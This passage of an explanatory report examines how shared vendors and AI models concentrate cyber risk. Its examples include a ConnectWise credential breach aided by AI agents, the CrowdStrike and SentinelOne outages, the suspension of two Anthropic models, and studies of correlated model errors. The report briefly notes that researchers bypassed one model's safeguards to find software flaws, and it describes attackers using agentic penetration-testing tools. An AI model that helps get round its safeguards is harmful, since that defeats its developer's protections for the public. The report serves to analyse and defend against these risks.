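The largest number is Microsoft's count of attempts, though press reports sometimes give it as the number of victims. Microsoft did not disclose how many tenants the intruders entered, though it could presumably count the successful sign-ins, since they went through its own systems. It also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone read or copied data.

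Huntress's figures cover only tenants whose logs it can see. In Burke (2026), *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon says that more than 1,000 tenants had sign-in activity. He adds that in some of the 300 apparent successes the ConnectWise application was not present, so the intruder got no access. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), published on November 11, almost four weeks after the breach, gives a slightly lower number of tenants with activity, but that figure also comes from Huntress.

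If sign-ins succeeded as often across Microsoft's 2,250 tenants as in Huntress's sample, the total would be just under 700. This is a rough guess, because Huntress's customers may not be typical and some of the successful sign-ins were empty. A better number may never appear, because ConnectWise cannot see into the tenants of its MSPs' clients, which the intruders connected to directly. Dustin Bolander, who owns an MSP and insures others, thinks some victims still do not know about the breach and that the true number will stay unknown.

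The intruders apparently entered about 3% of the tenants that Huntress reviewed. It is less clear what protected the rest than in the Kaseya attack, where differences between software versions protected many customers. Some of the other 97% may have used a different ConnectWise product. But the credential worked wherever Cloud Backup had approval, so others may have escaped only because they were not on the list.

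### One warning for many clients, and one switch

The same concentration also helped the defenders. A single tenant's log would have shown one sign-in by the client's own backup service, which is not alarming. Huntress could compare more than 10,000 tenants and see the same kind of sign-in in one after another.

Cioffi's company benefited from this. On October 16 his staff heard about the stolen credential and assumed the worst. Huntress told them that one client had a SkyKick product, but that it was already disabled and wasn't the affected application. Within several hours they had confirmed that no client was affected. Without a provider, eighty firms would each have had to hear the news, know that they had once approved SkyKick and find out how to check.

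ConnectWise's ability to revoke access centrally was just as valuable. The company made the stolen credential useless in every tenant at once, whereas Kaseya in 2021 had to ask customers to switch something off themselves.

But revocation removed only the access through ConnectWise's application. An intruder who has been inside a tenant can create new accounts there or give existing ones more privileges, and Raissipour told Burke that revocation did not make the MSPs' clients safe. Microsoft also warned that the intruders could use changes they had made to get back in after ConnectWise had repaired its own service. Palmer reports that in at least one tenant the intruder obtained the highest administrator role and tried to alter the permissions of other applications. These included an MSP's management tool and the application Huntress uses to watch for intruders, so one shared dependency could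 have given access to two more.

One company therefore closed the breach in a single step, but clients' accounts required thousands of separate inspections. Bolander doubts that many of those inspections will be good, because he says an MSP that charges $125 per client cannot afford proper security. He sells Microsoft 365 management software to MSPs, so he gains if they spend more. Still, most clients cannot tell a careful inspection from a hasty one, and an MSP has less reason to pay for a careful one if its contract caps its liability.

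### What AI changed for the attackers

Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a freely available system of AI agents for penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a company's systems by attacking them with its permission. Microsoft says the agents can go from examining a target to copying its data with little human help. ARTEX works with any AI model, so an AI company that blocked the group's account would have stopped the group only until it switched models. Groups in several regions now use ARTEX.

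It is uncertain how much of the ConnectWise breach the agents carried out. An ordinary script can sign in to a list of tenants a few seconds apart. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says its data is consistent with Microsoft's account, but describes scripted tools steered by an operator. AI probably made more difference after the sign-ins. Microsoft found that in some tenants the agents explored the organization and changed accounts and privileges. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), citing Microsoft, reports that in several attacks the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization.

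An intruder with access to hundreds of tenants used to need people to work through them, and a shortage of people protected many clients. Suppose a skilled person takes three hours to explore a tenant and secure a lasting way back in, and a team of five has a credential that opens 300 tenants. Working eight hours a day, the team gets through fewer than 30 tenants in two days. If the vendor then revokes the credential, more than 270 clients escape. If AI agents can work on all 300 tenants at once, they finish in three hours, and revoking the credential after two days protects no client from lasting damage. The team's numbers are invented, but the three hours and the two days are close to what happened in October.

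AI thus makes a shared credential more valuable to an attacker, and central revocation protects clients less unless it also becomes much faster. Raissipour told Kovar that people who review logs cannot keep up with attacks that come in bursts of seconds. He has an interest in saying so, since ConnectWise had been slow by that standard and is developing a product to detect such misuse of credentials. Still, the main wave took under two and a half hours, and the shutdown came two days later. A vendor could let software revoke access automatically when sign-ins look wrong, but a false alarm would then interrupt the backups of thousands of clients. If the vendor had withdrawn its permissions in the same way, those clients would have to wait for their MSPs to reconnect them.

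The most quoted figure for the attackers' speed, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, probably comes from the password campaign of the previous days, which peaked at 2,900 failures per minute. Kapko cites Microsoft as writing that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts per minute. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant would have taken less than a minute, but Huntress saw the sign-ins spread over more than two hours.

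That campaign, at its full speed and with the same AI system available to the group, failed to get the group into any of eight organizations. A single shared credential then gave the group access to perhaps several hundred within a morning. Speed helped the intruders once they were inside, but they got in through ConnectWise's standing access. Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, called the breach "one of many" in a wave of AI-driven attacks since early October. Microsoft sells defenses against such attacks, and his remark doesn't indicate how many of the others depended on a shared provider.

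### When an AI product holds the access

In the ConnectWise breach, the attackers used AI and the stolen access belonged to an ordinary backup service. In a 2025 breach, the AI was instead in the service whose access was stolen. That service was Drift, a chat tool from the American company Salesloft. Drift chats with visitors to companies' websites and passes their details to the companies' customer databases, so it has standing access to those databases, many of them at the cloud company Salesforce.

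Between August 8 and 18, 2025, intruders used stolen credentials from Drift, a marketing tool, to copy data from Salesforce customers. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organizations might be affected. The victims included the security vendors Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint. Their expertise did not protect them because the intruders used access that the companies had granted to Drift.

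Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access on August 20. As with ConnectWise, this protected every customer at once from further access but came too late for the data already stolen. Some of that data belonged to the victims' own customers, so a small firm could have a password stolen through Drift without ever having heard of it. Cloudflare disclosed that the intruders had copied the text of support requests, in which its customers sometimes paste passwords and other secrets, and advised customers to replace any they had shared that way.

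Okta, a company that manages sign-ins for other businesses, also used Drift but was not harmed in the campaign. It accepted Drift's credentials only from approved network addresses, so the stolen ones did not work. A similar rule might have stopped the ConnectWise intruders, who signed in from a commercial hosting company rather than the Microsoft cloud where the backup service normally runs. A dental practice can hardly be expected to know this, so the vendor, the MSP or Microsoft would have to set the rule for it.

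## Failures without an intruder: faulty updates, outages and withdrawn AI models

In October 2026, MSPs went without Cloud Backup for eleven days because ConnectWise switched it off to stop an intruder. A vendor's mistake or a government's order can also cut clients off when nobody has broken in. On July 19, 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security vendor CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

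### How one extra field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor on each computer. The sensor compares the computer's activity with rules for suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor gradually, after extensive tests. It sends new rules separately from its cloud, as small settings files, so that it can respond to new kinds of attack without changing the program.

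CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through four steps.

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The tests and the first four rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look for it.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules approved it, because that program also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
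4. The sensor looked in memory for a 21st value that did not exist, and crashed.

When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working. CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. Security vendors put software in the kernel so that it can monitor almost everything and start before malicious programs do. Because the sensor started so early, restarting the computer could crash Windows again.

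CrowdStrike's engineers wrote these rules, which the company says are separate from the AI models in the sensor. Those models came with new versions of the sensor, so a faulty AI model would probably have reached customers more slowly than the faulty rule did.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only Windows computers that were online in those 78 minutes could receive it. The release came just after midnight in New York, so an American dental practice that switched its computers off in the evening would have avoided the file, but one whose MSP kept them on overnight to install updates could have received it. In Sydney, the file arrived in the middle of the afternoon, during normal working hours.

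Cautious customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but this gave them no control over the rules, which went to every sensor version released from February onward.

On average, the update crashed almost 110,000 computers a minute. By comparison, the ScreenConnect attack reached 288 known computers in about 90 minutes.

The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the broad economic and social effects to the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services.

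### Why the repair took days

A crashed computer could repair itself only if it stayed on long enough after a restart to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection comes up sooner than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand. An encrypted disk might also require a recovery key, so an MSP that kept its clients' keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first.

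As a rough illustration, suppose that half of the computers each needed 15 minutes of someone's time. The work would take more than a million hours, or about 530 years for one person working full-time. At the same rate, an MSP the size of Progressive Computing, with 2,500 machines, would need about 310 hours plus travel time, much less than the company needed after the Kaseya attack.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. By July 24, more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online compared with the week before, and by July 29 about 99% were. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed computers recovered. If a third of all sensors had crashed, for example, 97% overall would mean that 91% of the crashed ones were back.

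CrowdStrike's own managed detection and response (MDR) service kept running throughout, so a client could have had a working security service while none of its computers worked. Criminals exploited the confusion by sending customers fake repair material, and CrowdStrike published its first warning about this less than a day after the crash.

### Small firms and the cost

Neither Microsoft's nor CrowdStrike's account breaks the crashed computers down by size of organization. CrowdStrike says it draws on the experience of tens of thousands of enterprises. If the crashed computers belonged to 30,000 customers, each would have had about 280 on average, far more than the dental practice's dozen. Small firms therefore probably owned few of the crashed computers, but many small firms that had never used CrowdStrike would have depended on a larger company that did.

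Most of the loss probably came from lost business, since even a million hours of repair at $50 an hour would cost only $50 million. CrowdStrike told customers that it had $4.0 billion in cash and expected its cash flow to help cover potential legal liabilities. It also referred them to the limits on liability in its standard contract.

In the earlier example of an MSP with 1,000 clients, the owners neglected precautions because they had too little to lose. CrowdStrike had far more at stake, yet it sent the rule to everyone at once. It says it trusted its checking program and the success of the four earlier rules. But that success was weak evidence, because none of those rules had used the 21st field.

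### Sending an update to a few computers first

In a staged rollout, a vendor sends an update to a small group of computers, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then sends it to larger groups. By August 2024 CrowdStrike had introduced staged rollouts for its rules. It had also given customers some control over where and when new rules arrive, added tests, and hired two outside companies to review its code. It had added a check to the sensor, meant to stop it from reading a value that does not exist.

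If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the computers, and had still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Releasing rules in stages has the disadvantage of delaying protection for later groups. In the ScreenConnect attack, if a new rule had been limited to a first group of computers for two hours, it would have reached the others after the intruder did. But CrowdStrike's rule of July 19 was meant to collect data on possible new techniques, so waiting a day would have done little harm. A vendor could reserve the fast route for emergencies, although rules written in an emergency are the most likely to contain mistakes.

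Letting customers choose when they receive an update creates a free-rider problem of the kind Varian described. Each customer would like others to test the update first, but if everyone waits, nobody finds out whether it is faulty. An MSP could partly solve this by installing updates first on its own computers and those of a few volunteers.

Staging also works only for faults that somebody notices quickly. CrowdStrike's process checks for crashes, poor performance and sudden rises in false alarms. An AI model that had started missing a certain kind of intrusion would cause none of these, so it would pass from group to group until every client had it. A vendor would need to run simulated intrusions in the first group to find the fault.

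A second precaution is a safe fallback, a reduced mode that takes over when something fails. For instance, a sensor could return to its last working set of rules after two crashes. The computer's protection would then be slightly outdated, but the dentist could still open the day's X-rays.

### SentinelOne's outage of May 2025

SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, had a different kind of failure on May 29, 2025, when its services could no longer reach one another. The company was moving its systems to a new setup in Amazon's cloud, and an old control program was still running. When someone created a new account, that program wrongly flagged the network settings as needing correction and replaced them with an empty list.

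According to SentinelOne (2025), the outage began at 13:37 UTC. Its engineers identified the missing settings 50 minutes later, but had to restore some manually and did not finish until 20:05. Until then, customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their protection. The company finished processing the delayed data at 10:00 the next morning, more than 20 hours after the outage began.

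The software on customers' computers kept running. SentinelOne says it continued to protect them because the company designs it to work without a constant cloud connection or a person to make decisions. But the company's managed response service could not see what was happening on those computers. If the software had blocked only part of an attack, no analyst would have known to investigate the rest.

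Other companies' clients lost monitoring too. IsDown's *Outage in Secureworks* (2025) reproduces a notice in which Secureworks, another security company, reported trouble receiving detection data from SentinelOne's products. IsDown's *Outage in NinjaOne* (2025) reports problems for customers of the remote-management company NinjaOne who used its connection to SentinelOne. According to Pingoru's *Cyderes incident* (2025), the managed provider Cyderes told its clients that response services would have no visibility but that their computers were still protected. Cyderes gave SentinelOne as its source, so its notice is not independent evidence that the protection worked.

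SentinelOne did not email all its customers until almost five hours after the outage began. It had no central status page separate from the infrastructure that had failed, and has since sped up plans for one. A dental practice could have spent the whole working day without knowing that nobody was monitoring its computers.

SentinelOne's separate systems for US government customers were unaffected. In October 2025, an outage in Amazon's cloud interrupted SentinelOne's service in one US region for 27 hours, according to Pingoru's *SentinelOne incident* (2025). SentinelOne again told customers that their computers were still protected.

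A security service can keep working when its cloud is unavailable only if the software on each computer can do much of the work itself. That usually requires deep access to Windows, which made CrowdStrike's mistake so damaging. If vendors instead leave more decisions to AI models in the cloud, a faulty update may do less harm, but computers will have less protection when the connection fails.

### A closed practice and an unwatched one

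The earlier examples allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of failure. The practice had a 5% yearly chance of a serious breach without a provider and a 1% yearly chance of a separate breach with a provider. A breach cost $100,000, and a day's closure cost $4,000.

If the practice lost all the provider's protection for 20 hours, its chance of a breach would rise by about 0.009 percentage points, which adds $9 to its expected loss. On these invented figures, even a year without protection would cost no more on average than one day's closure.

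The calculation assumes that intruders do not know about the outage. If they did, and were 100 times as likely to break in during it, one practice's expected loss would be about $900, which is still less than it would lose by closing for a day. But 1,000 practices with the same provider would have about nine extra breaches in 20 hours. The comparison would also change for a hospital or bank that would lose much more from a breach.

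Security software can be designed so that, when it fails, the computer either keeps running without protection or stops. For the dental practice, running without protection for a morning is better, as long as someone knows about it and fixes the software soon.

### Hurried repairs in November 2026

AI has recently made faulty updates more likely by increasing the number of updates. According to *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), four major American systems broke down within six days in November 2026. The disruptions included a halt to air traffic and problems at communications companies and banks.

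Officials found no evidence of an attack. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports the emerging explanation that AI tools were finding software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to rush to install fixes. The evidence is still indirect. Senior lawmakers blamed AI-discovered flaws, while the administration's witnesses at a November 18 hearing spoke of faster patching without saying that AI had found the flaws.

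Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the outages were unrelated to one another. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, replied that they were no coincidence, since everyone was "frantically patching systems." Both may be right, because organizations with no common supplier can still fail in the same week if they all have to hurry for the same reason.

Suppose an MSP installs 50 such fixes a month for all its clients, and one fix in 10,000 crashes the computers it reaches. The MSP can expect such a crash about once every 17 years. If AI triples the number of fixes, it can expect one about every five and a half years, even if the fixes are no worse. If vendors also test them less, the interval would be even shorter.

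Patching slowly also has risks, as the ransomware attacks through N-central showed in August 2026. Starks quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who called faster patching vital while accepting that it might cause more outages. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if technicians are not careful. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, drew the lesson that organizations need to withstand technical failures of every kind.

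A vendor may also take its own service offline while it prepares a fix. N-able briefly did this with the hosted version of N-central in November, after a researcher published flaws in the product (Jones, 2026, *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*). MSPs that used the hosted version temporarily lost their console, but their clients' computers could keep working.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

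On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same foundation model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked potentially dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, mainly for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, thought the government's real aim had been to block everyone, according to Stokel-Walker's *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt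 Cybersecurity* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, feared the decision would set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and that these models were not uniquely good at finding flaws.

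The second argument weakens the first. If other models find the same flaws, withdrawing these two has little effect on either attackers or defenders. Anthropic's own tests showed that several older and rival models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Yet Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in general. The company had a commercial interest in both statements.

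Results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggest that the choice of model matters. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, after finding 22 security-related flaws with the older Opus 4.6. The searches may have differed in scope and effort, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

### What could replace the missing models

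Customers had substitutes from the first evening, because the order left all of Anthropic's other models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were also available. Since Fable 5's launch, security requests blocked by its safeguards could go to the older Opus 4.8, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* recommended sending security work to Opus 4.8 from the start.

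No managed provider is publicly known to have had a service failure because of the withdrawal, though there may have been undisclosed failures. Vidoc Security argues that the shutdown left some defenders less well equipped, which is a milder effect than an interrupted service. It advises companies to make sure they can send the same task to more than one AI provider.

The episode was a mild test because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few companies could have depended on it yet. Losing a model that an MDR service had used for a year would be harder. Analysts set the service's playbooks and confidence levels for a particular model, and a substitute may give high confidence ratings to different cases. The provider might connect the substitute within an hour but still need days to find out what it missed.

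A weaker substitute is far better than none. If Sophos had to replace the AI that closes 52% of its MDR cases with one that closed only 45%, its analysts' workload would rise by about 15%, whereas it would roughly double if they had no AI at all.

A second model from the same company is a less reliable fallback than one from a competitor. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June because the order named only two models, but an order against Anthropic as a whole, or the company's bankruptcy, would have removed all three. But if every provider chose the same competitor, that company might not have enough computing capacity to serve them all on the same day.

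A withdrawn model can also come back changed. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic said would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A provider that had built a product on the model would have needed to retest that product, even though the provider had changed nothing.

### What decides the harm

| Failure | Time to reach customers | What kept working | Available substitute |
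|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | CrowdStrike's monitoring service, but not the crashed computers | None until someone repaired the computer |
| SentinelOne, May 2025 | Minutes | Computers and, by the company's account, their local protection | Local protection, without analysts |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same evening | All other Anthropic models | Older models and competitors' models |

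CrowdStrike's failure did much more harm than the other two because its update stopped the computers themselves and left customers with nothing to fall back on. All three failures reached customers within hours, so speed alone does not explain the difference. A staged rollout matters most when there is no fallback, because it limits how many clients fail before anyone notices. Even a sudden loss for every customer may cause little more than inconvenience if a good substitute is ready, as it was in June 2026.

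Different organizations are responsible for these precautions. Only the vendor can design its software to survive a bad update, and the MDR company has to arrange and test a second AI model. The MSP can delay routine updates for most of its clients and store their recovery keys somewhere that remains accessible if their computers fail. The dental practice can print the next day's appointments every evening, so that it still has a list of patients to call if its computers crash overnight.

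## Experiments on whether AI models fail together

When Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026, customers could switch to a competitor's models. A second supplier protects a security service against that kind of loss, but helps much less with missed attacks if both suppliers' models miss the same ones. Two dental practices whose security providers share no supplier could then suffer the same kind of intrusion in the same week.

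### What two models miss together

When two AI models each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both if their errors are independent, and 10% do if their errors are identical. Error correlation, written *ρ*, measures where a pair of models falls between these cases, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The share of cases that both get wrong is

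*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% plus *ρ* times 9%, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, that share is 3.7%. The second model then misses 37% of the attacks that got past the first, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The worry about shared models comes partly from research on hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied firms that can rank applicants using either a common algorithm or their own judgment. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment, so that each firm gains by using it, the firms together may hire worse people. When firms judge separately, one may hire a good applicant whom another has overlooked.

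In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested for a related danger they call outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. Systems that shared training data reliably showed more of it. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task. Two security companies that both use Anthropic's models may therefore have different blind spots.

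Later theory on hiring is partly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in one type of job market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. But firms in a job market compete for applicants, so one firm can gain from another's mistake, while a dental practice gains nothing when a neighbor's security provider misses an intruder.

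### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes among language models, the text-based foundation models behind most AI agents. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

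Two good models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, while random choice would give about 13%. On Helm the average was 60%, while random choice would give 33%.

Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture, or basic model design, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. A provider that buys the best models from two leading companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

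A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Published supplier lists would not have revealed this similarity.

An alert has only two possible verdicts, harmless or malicious, so two models that are both wrong about it necessarily agree. A security service needs to know how often both are wrong. The 60% figure by design does not measure this, so it does not mean that two models have 60% of their missed attacks in common.

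Kim and colleagues' simulated job market comes closer to the security problem, because an applicant whom every firm rejects is like an attack that every provider misses. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 firms using various models, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Using different models removed most of the overlap, and some of the applicants who still got no interview may have been unsuitable.

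### Larger panels of models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average.

Kohli converts the average correlation of 0.39 into a number of independent votes. For *k* models, this is

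*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. A service like Huntress's Athena brings in a human analyst when the evidence is thin or its agents disagree, so if the agents confidently make the same mistake, nothing prompts the analyst to look. People disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so models might share fewer errors on alerts with a definite answer. But he found similar results on other tasks.

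With more than two models, the correlation between pairs is not enough to predict how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each miss 10% of attacks, and any two of them both miss 1%, as they would if they were independent. The share of attacks that all three miss could be anywhere between 0% and 1%. If the three models were fully independent, it would be 0.1%.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the uncertainty range is wide, from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also count as a shared failure. Chen had already replaced an automatic grader that misjudged one model's accuracy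 by 26 percentage points.

### Variety or accuracy

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families on true-or-false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one reading method, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

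The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two models that each miss 10% of attacks, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's miss rate to 8% also reduces joint misses to 3.3%. A provider that chose a less accurate second model for variety could easily lose more than it gained.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often models would miss the same attacks.

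### Tests on security alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. AI agents investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, and decided which to dismiss and which to pass to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues tried five ways of organizing the work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For example, one decided after a few searches, and another took a majority vote of three investigations.

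Each of the five methods missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. All five missed the same 26 and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all five would have missed about 9 and caught about 4. The failures were clearly related, but 199 alerts would still have reached an analyst if a warning from any one method had been enough. The same foundation model can thus miss quite different attacks, depending on the system around it.

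Many of the misses occurred because agents tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found no records, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a method that requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. Separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and make the final decision. With the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 and caught 23 of the 26 that all the other methods had missed. Three of its seven misses came from log entries that differed from harmless ones only in details such as the time, so another model with the same data might have missed them too.

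Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with other models on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each missed four attack alerts and raised one false alarm. They disagreed on only two alerts, so both must have missed at least three of the same attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 0.3 of the same attack alerts on average.

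With the same method, Google's Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts, including those that GPT-4.1 and Qwen had missed, but it raised about 31 false alarms instead of one. A provider could use such a model as a second check if its analysts had time for the extra alerts.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 25 security incidents to investigate, with 229 questions in all. On average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, and GPT-5 answered 81%. Claude got every question right in eight incidents and GPT-5 in five. The paper does not report how much the two models' failures overlap, but its results by category show that GPT-5 fully solved at least two incidents that Claude did not. Together, the two models fully solved between 10 and 13 of the 25 incidents.

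| Test | Cases | Cases where all failed | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods with one model (Tsegai and colleagues) | 225 attack alerts | 26 | About 9 |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B (Tsegai and colleagues) | 54 attack alerts | 3 or 4 | About 0.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (Jajodia and colleagues) | 25 incidents | 12 to 15 not fully solved | About 14 |

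The third result is compatible with independent errors, but it is a weak test because a single wrong answer makes an incident count as a failure. The attack alerts also varied little, since 220 of the 225 came from two kinds of automated scanning. An agent that misjudges one such alert may well misjudge many others like it.

Models' results also overlap in a related task, finding software flaws. In *QuiLL* (2025), most models recognized many of the same flaws, and there were several others that none could correctly explain.

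Newer models miss less. In *LEGION* (2026), a test of longer investigations published in November, leading agents reported 91% to 96% of what they should have found. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the errors such accurate models still make may be more alike. Better models can still reduce joint failures. If two models' miss rates each fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of attacks that both miss falls from 3.7% to 3.1%.

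These studies compare models, or different ways of using one model. None compares which attacks commercial security providers miss, so a dental practice cannot use them to find out whether Sophos and Arctic Wolf would miss the same intruder.

### Could one AI defender vary its behavior?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers a future in which one or a few AI systems defend many organizations. A weakness in their methods, or in the settings they prefer, could then expose many targets at once. Suppose two settings seem equally safe, and an AI agent chooses the same one for 1,000 clients. If that setting later proves weak, all 1,000 have the weakness. A thousand human administrators would probably not all have made the same choice.

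Lohn also gives two reasons why AI may not make matters worse. Operators could tell an AI to vary its decisions, which is hard to arrange among thousands of people. And cyber defense was already concentrated before AI, with a few operating systems, cloud companies and main antivirus providers, the last of which work closely together. He calls his assessments preliminary.

The instruction to vary could work well for choices between equally good settings. An intruder who learned how to get into one client would then have to start again at many of the others. But support would cost more, because technicians could no longer assume that a repair that worked for one client would work for the next.

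Random variation helps less with detection, because a model that misses an attack may keep missing it however often it tries. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, the majority vote across three separate investigations with extra randomness still missed 54% of the attack alerts. AIDA's stricter procedure did much better with the same model. So a provider that wants variety from one model should probably change how the model investigates, not just how random its answers are.

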